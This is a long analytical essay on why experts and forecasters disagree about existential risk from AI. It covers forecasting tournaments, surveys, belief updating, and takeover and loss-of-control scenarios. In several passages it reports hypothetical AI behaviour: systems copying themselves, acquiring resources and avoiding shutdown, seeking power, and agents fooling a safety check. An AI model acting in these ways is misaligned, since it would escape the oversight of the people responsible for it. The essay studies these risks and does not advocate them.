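The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger issue. They and FRI came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if that event happened.

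FRI then calculated how much of a person's uncertainty the answer to each question would remove on average. In its example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, on a scale where finding out whether the catastrophe happens removes all of it. The most informative question would remove about 5% for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

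One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it a 1% chance. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, ten times as high as before, and the median concerned participant would put it at 25%. The two would still be five log-odds units apart.

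The 5% figure also reflects a mathematical limit on how far the sceptics could expect to move. If a person's beliefs are consistent, the average of the estimates she expects to hold later must equal her estimate now. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think there is a 20% chance that she will later put it at 1%, because that alone would bring her average to 0.2%. She could still raise her estimate a lot, but she has to consider that unlikely. FRI also didn't ask how people would react to several surprising events happening together, which might move them further than any single event.

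The two groups cared about different evidence. For the median concerned participant, one of the most informative questions was whether highly respected alignment researchers would change their minds. That participant would put the risk at 6% if the researchers did and 32% if they didn't. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Both groups therefore expected to learn from people they already trusted. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among such people would signal important new evidence, but participants may also defer to their peers. People who defer to different peers can read the same news and still disagree widely.

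Some popular topics turned out to matter very little. For example, the median person in either group would not change their estimate of existential risk after learning whether American economic growth averaged more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall, and both clearly beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The experts were closer on that question, but the two groups' similar overall records give us little reason so far to trust one more than the other about 2100.

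### Agreement over a thousand years

The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected AI to become very capable this century, so rapid progress does not necessarily favour the concerned group. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that people would still be needed for many uncommon tasks. FRI says it has yet to explain the centuries between the sceptics' two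 dates. Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement over whether takeoff lasts months or years is much smaller.

The two groups' estimates are much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40% that AI will severely harm humanity in that period, and the sceptics gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result and notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years.

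This agreement is easy to overinterpret because FRI both extended the deadline by nine centuries and counted milder outcomes, such as misaligned AI halving the population or people rating their well-being below 4 out of 10. Another question kept the deadline of 2100 but widened the event to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a gap of 5.5 log-odds units. This is smaller than the 7.7 for existential catastrophe but still very large, so the sceptics' doubt that AI could kill everyone explains only part of the disagreement.

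FRI reports that the groups have different long-run expectations about when AI will far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. This fits the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, where the largest gap was over whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity.

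Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that were not specific to AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and expected humanity to face a similar danger once AI was much more capable. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

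Readers disagreed about whether this last difference is one of worldview. One said we would first need to know whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they don't, they may be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to convince people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

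The third point has some merit, but less than it seems to. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody yet knows how well that skill carries over to questions about the end of the century.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

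*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that many AI experts are unconcerned because they don't know the safety literature. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The survey measured agreement with nine statements, and the published results don't include any probabilities of doom.

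Field found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool: future systems won't have their own goals, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent: sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These are clusters of beliefs rather than two separate groups of people, and many experts must hold some of each. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

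The survey also asked how well respondents knew various technical terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. People who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

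The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. And an expert can know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, but far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence".

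The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that concern comes from not knowing how AI works.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage, such as a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. None of the passages had a clear effect. A few minutes' reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the sceptics in FRI's study barely changed their estimates after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject, even though they could explain the main arguments.

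Only about 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Their average answers to the nine statements all match a whole number divided by seven (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.29 is 30/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of these researchers answered. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about how safety researchers differ from one another.

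### Facts, forecasts, causes and values

People can disagree about AI risk because they believe different facts, expect different things to happen, have different ideas about what causes what, or hold different values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast to try to measure how much each of these matters. They posted the first version in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

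They had language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then split the summaries into conclusions and their premises. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated. This produced 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk.

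Koçak, Puranam and Truong paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. The models then took each pair through three steps:

1. They asked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, they dropped the pair. This left 7,526.
2. They looked for *divergences*, places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing, and labelled each one as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative.
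3. They asked whether each divergence would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. If it wouldn't, they counted it as a *root divergence*.

LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that developers can add safeguards along the way, as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven divergences between the two men. Four, including the conflict between these analogies, depended on whether AI will develop gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, so the models counted that forecast as a root. The other two roots were whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's usual pattern of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

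The table covers every existential-risk pair in which the models found a divergence. The second column shows how common each type of premise was in the arguments, which is how often we would expect people to diverge over it if every type were equally contentious. The definitional row is the remainder after the other four.

| Type | Share of root divergences | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
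| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Facts made up the largest share of the premises but were only half as common among the roots. Forecasts were more than twice as common among the roots as among the premises. So the guests mostly accepted similar facts about the present and past but disagreed about where AI is heading and how it will behave.

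The exact percentages depend on uncertain labels. In LeCun and Yampolskiy's case, the models labeled one root of the disagreement causal and another factual, but both depend on whether people could recover from an AI disaster. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the arguments were extracted accurately, but it doesn't test whether the labels or roots are right.

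The finding about values also calls for caution. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that speakers often leave their values unstated, but argue that their method recovers many of these values. They also cite FRI's study as independent evidence that moral conflict isn't the main cause of disagreement. But FRI asked for the probability of a precisely defined event, and moral views have little bearing on whether the world's population falls below one million. Values matter more when people must decide which outcomes count as catastrophic, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

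Podcast interviews can show how prominent people defend their opinions in public, but not how common those opinions are or how the guests came to hold them, and Koçak and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The interviews also span a long period, so an optimist interviewed in 2018 may disagree with a pessimist interviewed in 2026 partly because the pessimist has seen eight more years of AI progress.

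### Differences among the worried

The concerned group in FRI's study is some of the best evidence in this work of how much proponents disagree with one another. Its forecasts began at 4–65% and ended at 2.4–55%, a range of about 5.5 log-odds units both times, which is nearly as wide as the gap between Carlsmith and Soares in 2021. At the end, the group's lowest forecast, 2.4%, was just above the sceptics' highest, 2%, and far below its own highest, 55%. Eight weeks of debate didn't bring the concerned participants closer together, although they spent much of that time arguing with sceptics rather than with one another.

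FRI recognises that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely and how likely they were, and suggests that future research could identify the different schools of thought. Bensinger's 2021 survey compared safety researchers with one another, but it mainly shows how much they disagreed, not which beliefs caused the disagreement.

Koçak and colleagues' method could compare pessimists with each other, but it would probably miss many of their differences. Suppose one guest thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, another thinks there is a 90% chance, and both conclude that the danger is serious. The method's first step would drop this pair because one person could hold both conclusions.

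The study shows that pessimists give a variety of reasons. The models sorted their causal arguments into 32 mechanisms. The main one, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in only 14 arguments by 12 speakers. The figure of 32 depends on how finely the models divided the arguments, so we can't treat it as a count of separate theories.

Concerned participants in FRI's study also drew different conclusions from the same hypothetical event. FRI asked participants what their estimates would be if the economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. One concerned participant, whom FRI calls Xander, would lower their estimate to about 25%, because such growth would mean that AGI, and almost certainly superintelligence, had existed without killing everyone that year. But the concerned group's median estimate was higher if the growth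 happened (26%) than if it didn't (about 20%), so at least one of the others must have seen it as a bad sign.

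## Do proponents change their estimates in the same direction?

How people revise their estimates can also show whether they share a theory. If two people agree on the theory and differ only about details, the same news should move their estimates in the same direction, and enough of it should make those estimates converge.

Suppose Anna and Ben agree that the chance of catastrophe is 80% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard and Ben thinks there is an 80% chance, so her estimate of catastrophe is 24% and his is 66%. Then they learn of an experimental result that is four times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Anna's estimate rises to 45% and Ben's to 76%, so the gap shrinks from 42 points to 31. After enough results like this, both estimates would be close to 80%.

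Someone with a different theory might find the same news reassuring. People who share a theory can also change their estimates in opposite directions if they hear different news, or if one of them starts answering a different question. For both reasons, real revisions are much messier than Anna's and Ben's.

### How much change a person can expect

Contrary to a common belief, a consistent reasoner can predict which way new evidence will move her, as Carlsmith explains in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that she will soon become more confident. She can't raise her estimate in advance because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. Her possible future estimates must still average out to her present one, which is the same rule that limited FRI's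 sceptics.

This limits the chance she can give to becoming much more worried. Let p be her present estimate, and let q be the chance that it will later be at least x times as high. Those cases contribute at least q × x × p to the average of her possible later estimates. Since that average is p, q can't be more than 1/x. She should therefore see at most a 50% chance that her estimate will double and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The same limit applies to the probability of survival. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance that she will ever come down to 99%, because her probability of survival would have to rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

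Worry can still rise predictably within these limits. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Grace, of a woman in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. She thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. She is 80% sure that there won't be a sign, in which case her estimate will rise to 10%. People who think dangerous AI is likely but not certain may be in a similar position. They should expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches, but a jump to 50% would need a further explanation.

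Carlsmith thinks people often make such jumps because a danger doesn't feel real until it is close. Imagine someone who sees an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. She puts the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. If actually meeting such a model would make her say 50%, her estimate today should be 42%. When the model comes out and she becomes much more worried, she may only be correcting an old mistake. (Carlsmith doesn't think people should always defer to their future fears. Someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't adopt in advance the estimate she will give on the plane.)

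### Old and new estimates

Carlsmith's rise from 5% to over 10% is the clearest case, because he kept the event and the deadline the same. His original figure, combined with a 65% chance of APS systems by 2070, implied that once such systems existed he would see about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He isn't sure that he had enough bad news in between to justify doubling his estimate, and suggests that he may have been wrong before.

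In November 2025, as he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline, so we can't tell whether this is higher or lower than his 2022 estimate. But he said that working out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely had made him more pessimistic. The plan relies on either luck or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem quickly. People would struggle to check those systems' work and couldn't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most.

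Other people's revisions are harder to interpret. AI Impacts lists two dated estimates each for Shlegeris, Grace and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, but doesn't record why the estimates changed. The table adds figures for Wildeford, Kokotajlo and Hinton.

| Person | One estimate | Another estimate | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5%, 2021 | Over 10%, 2022 | Yes |
| Wildeford | About 25%, before his 2023 revision | 22%, 2023 | Apparently |
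| Shlegeris | 50%, 2020 | 25%, 2023 | No: existential risk, then an AI coup |
| Grace | 7%, 2022 | 19%, 2023 | No: AI destroys the world, then a bad future under AI agents |
| Armstrong | 33–50%, 2014 | 5–30%, 2020 | No: only the first concerns superintelligence specifically |
| Kokotajlo | 65%, review of Carlsmith's report | 70%, 2023 | No: Carlsmith's event, then "AI doom" |
| Hinton | 10% within 20 years | 10–20% within 30 years | No: different deadlines |

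The new wording alone could account for the changes in Shlegeris's and Grace's figures. The same may be true of Hinton's, although The Guardian reported in a 2024 headline that he had shortened the odds of extinction. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes his 10% for the next 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over 20 years becomes about 15% over 30, which is the middle of his 10–20% range. The two figures are therefore consistent with Hinton not having changed his mind.

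That leaves Carlsmith and Wildeford, who moved in opposite directions. Wildeford's estimate changed by only about a quarter of a unit in base-2 log-odds, and Carlsmith's changed by about one unit if we take his new figure as 10%. Both changes are smaller than the two-unit swings Christiano has reported from one day to the next.

The concerned participants in FRI's 2023 study provide a better comparison, because they answered the same question twice. Those who changed their forecasts all lowered them, some because of how regulators and the public were reacting to AI. Carlsmith wrote his essay at about the same time and reported that his gut had become more worried over the previous six months, as he watched AI get better. He also noted that the world had been more sympathetic to concern about AI than some pessimists had expected. A person's estimate could have gone either way that spring,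 depending on whether the new models or the public reaction surprised them more, so opposite changes wouldn't have shown that people held different theories.

### Bengio becomes more hopeful

Bengio has changed his outlook twice. For years he assumed that any serious danger from AI was far in the future, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that he felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He now thinks he had avoided the subject because it threatened his view of his own work, until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future. In July 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%.

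In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He credited his research on a proposal he calls *Scientist AI*. He was doing that research at LawZero, a non-profit that launched in June 2025.

Developers train today's language models first to predict what a person would write next, and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio thinks the first stage can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and the second can teach it to win approval in ways nobody intended. A Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether statements are true. It would train on much the same text, but most sentences would be labeled as something somebody said, and a much smaller number, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, would be labeled as true.

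The system would have to find the facts that best explain all of this data. For example, if many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief. Users could then ask the system about the world, rather than about what a person would say, and get a probability and an estimate of how reliable that probability is. Bengio argues that a pure predictor would have no goals, just as a weather model has no goal of making it rain. Companies could first use it to check actions proposed by ordinary AI agents and block any that it predicts will cause harm.

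One worry is that people could easily turn the predictor into an agent by asking how likely each action is to achieve some goal and then taking the most promising one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he now wants to do almost exactly that while keeping the system safe. He recognises that a clever agent might find plans that a separate safety check wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. He proposes training the agent and the check together, and having the system reject any question when its confidence in its answer is too low.

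That protection works only if the system can tell when it is unreliable, which may be hardest in the unfamiliar situations where an agent's plans are most dangerous. Bengio's mathematical argument also assumes a predictor that fully minimises its training objective, and he accepts that real neural networks always make mistakes. LawZero plans to compare small models trained this way with ordinary ones, which should at least show whether the method makes them more honest and whether it makes them less capable.

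Critics also doubt that Scientist AI will arrive in time. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million, while training a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. The group could adapt an existing model more cheaply, but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

Bengio was still optimistic in April, mainly because of eight months of further mathematical work. However, he said a small group using AI to seize power is now probably a bigger danger than losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to avoid losing control. He also complained that companies are on course to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, which he called the most "crazy, dangerous bet".

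Neither Goldman's article nor Wiblin's summary includes a new probability, so we don't know whether Bengio's 20% estimate has changed. That figure covered deliberate misuse as well as loss of control. If loss of control made up half of it, and he has since halved that part, his total would be 15%, a change of only half a log-odds unit. He may also be confident that a safe design exists without being confident that companies will use it.

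Carlsmith and Bengio both spent much of 2025 working on ways to make superintelligence safe, and one became more pessimistic while the other became more optimistic. They were studying different plans, which may explain the divergence, although we would also expect it from people with different theories. We would learn more if each of them judged the other's plan.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

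When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its safety committee in September 2026, he wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He may seem to have become far more pessimistic since 2023, when he gave takeover a 22% chance, because "expect" suggests a probability above 50%.

But Christiano's 22% estimate allowed for the possibility that people would improve alignment in time, while the new statement assumes they won't. The new statement also differs from his 2023 estimate of about 50% for takeover by the systems humans build if people made no effort, because people could try hard and still fail to make alignment more robust. He could therefore have held all three views at once. His remark that most people "could" die also fits his earlier figures, which implied an even chance that most people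 would die within ten years if AI took over.

The roughly 50% he gave in his Hinton Lectures for careless development is a closer match, because that scenario resembles the no-effort condition from 2023. His view of how dangerous such development would be may therefore have hardly changed.

He seems to expect the danger sooner. In the September statement he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that it rises to about 6% a year after the first year. Either his total estimate has gone up from the 22% he gave in 2023, or he now places more than two thirds of that risk before late 2029.

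Christiano gives two reasons for his concern. First, he thinks developers could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that the six months after that could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thinks recent incidents show that the resulting danger is no longer only theoretical. The first reason is largely about timing. Someone who always expected the danger to arrive with powerful AI should report a higher short-term risk as powerful AI gets closer.

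Christiano's new role makes the statement harder to interpret. One reader believed that being a director had softened his tone, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Christiano also calls his numbers "all-things-considered", so they may partly reflect other people's opinions.

### Have the estimates drawn together?

There is too little data to say. When Astral Codex Ten listed estimates in March 2023, MacAskill was at 3%, Christiano at 10–20% and Yudkowsky above 90%. MacAskill's later range of 1–40% includes his old figure, so it doesn't show which way he moved. Christiano's later estimate of 15% over three years is inside his old range but covers a much shorter period. Yudkowsky still expects everyone to die if humanity stays on its present course. Carlsmith doubled his estimate, which brought it closer to Soares's 2021 figure, but Soares no longer gives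 a number, so we can't measure the gap now.

The estimates of FRI's concerned participants didn't converge either, but eight weeks is a short time, and people who share a theory may need much stronger evidence than they saw that spring before their estimates do.

The record probably also overstates how likely proponents are to become more worried. Someone whose estimate rises from 5% to 30% has good reason to publish the new number, as reporters do to ask for it. Someone whose estimate falls from 5% to 0.1% may move on to another subject, and would no longer count as a proponent.

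## Do proponents share one core theory or hold several?

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about why their views on AI risk differed. After working through Carlsmith's report, Soares guessed that Carlsmith was approaching the subject from "a different angle altogether", one that seemed foreign to Soares. Carlsmith replied that he was more hopeful than Soares about many separate things, and that these differences added up.

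He named eight of them: how easy alignment is, when AI arrives, how fast takeoff is, whether developers can get by without APS systems, how hard it is for one AI system to overpower everyone else, how competent society is, how well people can correct mistakes, and whether the whole debate contains some basic confusion. If he is right, two people can share a theory and still give probabilities 72 percentage points apart.

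### How far small differences can go

Moving from 5% to 95% raises the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. Four independent judgments can produce this change if each multiplies the odds by about 4.4, which takes the probability from 5% to 19%, 50%, 81% and finally 95%.

A factor of 4.4 is not a huge disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that weak regulation is a bad sign. Anna thinks weak regulation is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and Ben thinks it is nine times as likely. That judgment alone makes their odds differ by a factor of 4.5. Even smaller differences could explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. Their odds differed by a factor of about 64, so eight equal and independent differences would each have to multiply the odds by only 1.7, which is like moving from 50% to 63%.

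The differences may not be independent. If they were, we might expect Soares to be more hopeful than Carlsmith on some of the report's six premises, but Soares and Kokotajlo both gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for all six. An underlying cause, such as a general distrust of institutions or a greater willingness to be confident, could be shifting all the answers in the same direction. This is only modest evidence, though, because two people chosen for having very different totals will usually differ in the same direction on most of the premises.

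### The case for one core

In his comments, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, though he thought that number was much too low. He also stressed how much he and Carlsmith agreed on, including the overall framing of the problem and which questions to ask. He assigned his own probability to each of Carlsmith's premises, which would have been difficult if he had thought the argument was about the wrong thing.

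Proponents may share one core theory, that very capable machines with the wrong goals would have reasons to seek power and that humans could permanently lose control. Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Christiano all accept this. Their judgments about when such machines will arrive, the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of governments would then be what Lakatos called auxiliary hypotheses.

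But two people can assign probabilities to the same sentence and mean different things by it. Soares, for example, substituted his own idea of which AI systems are dangerous. According to an Alignment Newsletter summary of his comments, he reached his short timelines by a very different kind of argument, which made it hard to find more specific points of disagreement. The premises are therefore better evidence that proponents agree on what could go wrong than that they share reasons for expecting it.

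### The case for several

Critch provides the best evidence that proponents hold more than one theory. His 80% is close to Soares's 77%, but *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (Critch, 2023) breaks it down in a way that Soares would not. The 80% is the chance that humanity fails to survive the next 50 years for any reason, although Critch thinks AI will probably be a crucial part of the cause. He gives 15–25% to extinction by a single out-of-control AI system, and about 50% to extinction some years *after* developers have built AGI systems that obey their creators and users. In the second case, he expects people to gradually lose control of the world economy until some combination of pollution, resource depletion and war kills everyone.

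In 2024 Critch raised his total probability of catastrophe to 85% by about 2050. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he attributes 35 points of this to losing control of one of the first AGI systems and the other 50 to a process he calls *industrial dehumanization*. In this process, automated industries start to supply everything that other automated industries need, so the economy can run without humans as workers or customers. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate this and gain power from it, until they die too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Making AI obedient doesn't solve this, because the AI would obey those people too.

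The table shows how much risk would remain if researchers found a way to rule out any loss of control to misaligned AI and the relative chances of all the other outcomes stayed the same.

| Person | Event and total | Part from takeover or loss of control | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly ruined future, 46% | 22% | 31% |
| Critch, 2023 | Extinction, 80% | 15–25% | 73–76% |
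| Critch, 2024 | Extinction, 85% | 35% | 77% |

Christiano's 31%, for example, is his 24% for other kinds of ruin divided by his 78% chance of no takeover. Soares's 77% would fall to zero because it covers only catastrophes that misaligned AI causes by seeking power, not any other disasters he might expect. The same breakthrough would therefore refute Soares's argument for catastrophe but leave most of Critch's intact, even though their probabilities are almost the same.

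The part of Christiano's estimate that isn't about takeover includes two dangers that don't require an AI system to seek power. He told AXRP in 2021 that AI could compress changes that used to take centuries into a few years, so the wars and coordination failures of many generations might arrive almost at once. He compared blaming AI for such a catastrophe to blaming the industrial revolution for a nuclear war. He also feared that AI would change how people think and talk about what they want. They might end up content with values they would now reject, and nobody outside society could point out the mistake.

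*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. It presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

A core theory broad enough to cover both Christiano's gradual takeover and Critch's industrial dehumanization would explain very little. In both scenarios, people hand over work to AI until they can't take it back. But Christiano's AI systems pursue goals that humans don't share, while Critch's may be doing exactly what their users ask. A theory that covers both has to leave out misalignment, which leaves little more than the claim that AI could permanently end human control, and nearly every proponent believes that by definition.

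Sorting people by a single question doesn't work well either. The chart from Simon Fraser University groups them by whether they think external control of AI would be enough, in categories from "tractable" to "near-certain". Critch doesn't fit well on any such scale, because most of the risk he sees comes from AI systems that people *can* control individually.

### Exchanging one judgment at a time

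A narrower comparison excludes Critch and covers only Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates of the probability of takeover. If the two share a theory and differ only in their judgments, replacing Christiano's judgments with Yudkowsky's should turn Christiano's low estimate into a high one.

Christiano himself suggested the first replacement, raising his takeover estimate from 22% to 44% for someone who feels sure that the problem is hard. This multiplies the odds by 2.8, but going from 22% to 95% would take a factor of 67, so the replacement covers only about a quarter of the distance on a logarithmic scale.

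Different expectations about human effort could explain most of the remaining gap between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates. Christiano's 80–90% chance of takeover if people neglect alignment indefinitely is an average over worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. If the two are equally likely, and the chance of takeover without any effort is 75% in the easy case, it must be 95% in the hard case for the average to be 85%. Christiano's estimate is therefore compatible with one near Yudkowsky's if alignment is hard and people's efforts achieve almost nothing.

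Yudkowsky expects people to try to prevent a catastrophe and fail. His estimate for a friendlier political world helps show whether this is mainly distrust of institutions. If only two decision-makers could ever build AGI, he wrote, humanity would be vastly safer, but its chance of survival would still not be above 50%. So even without his political pessimism, the chance of catastrophe is at least 50%, which is already higher than Christiano's estimate if alignment is hard. Most of that remaining estimate must rest on his reasons for thinking that even well-organised attempts will usually fail.

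### Catastrophe unless something prevents it

Yudkowsky made that remark in one of two long written conversations with Ngo in September 2021, which Soares moderated so that the two could find out why they disagreed. In the first conversation, Yudkowsky set out an argument with roughly these steps:

1. After somebody builds AGI that can scale to dangerous levels, only a few groups will have it for a while, perhaps three months to two years if things go well.
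2. After that, too many groups will have a system that destroys the world if they make it intelligent enough.
3. Somebody therefore has to do something during that period that stops this from happening. Yudkowsky calls this a *pivotal act*. His example, which he says he doesn't actually plan to carry out, is to build tiny machines that melt every advanced computer chip.
4. As far as he can tell, no such act is possible for humans alone, or they could do it now.
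5. People therefore need a powerful AI that they have aligned well enough to perform the act without killing everyone.

In this argument, catastrophe happens unless a particular rescue succeeds, so anyone who expects survival has to say what the rescue is. Ngo suggested having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than the chip-melting machines, because the AI would need to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

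Ngo said he was uncertain over "a broad range of possibilities" for how hard the problem would be, and he didn't claim to have another solution. Christiano has similarly said that he has very little idea how real a problem takeover will be, and that nobody has persuaded him that it is a very strong default. Both think they can give survival a good chance without first identifying a solution, because disaster may not be inevitable.

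In the second conversation, Yudkowsky said people should stay open to a "miracle", meaning good luck they hadn't foreseen. Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save humanity. Yudkowsky didn't want to give a number, but when Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%, he answered "less". He added that this was largely because people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

The choice of default can matter enormously. In the earlier example of two lists, 72.5% of cases met neither all the requirements for catastrophe nor all those for survival. If all of those cases count as survival, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and if they all count as catastrophe, it is 77.5%. Two people could therefore agree on every number they had explicitly estimated and still be as far apart as Carlsmith and Soares. (The list for survival used illustrative numbers, so this shows what a default can do and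 not what separates the two men.)

### A core claim, a prior or a conclusion?

A default could be a starting assumption that people bring to the evidence, which statisticians call a *prior*. A passage in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, reads this way. It argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing which one it will have is no reason to think good and bad outcomes equally likely. That much is right, since 50% isn't a neutral starting point. But car factories reliably produce cars even though most possible arrangements of steel and rubber aren't cars. Similarly, counting possible goals gives a probability only with a further assumption about how training selects among them.

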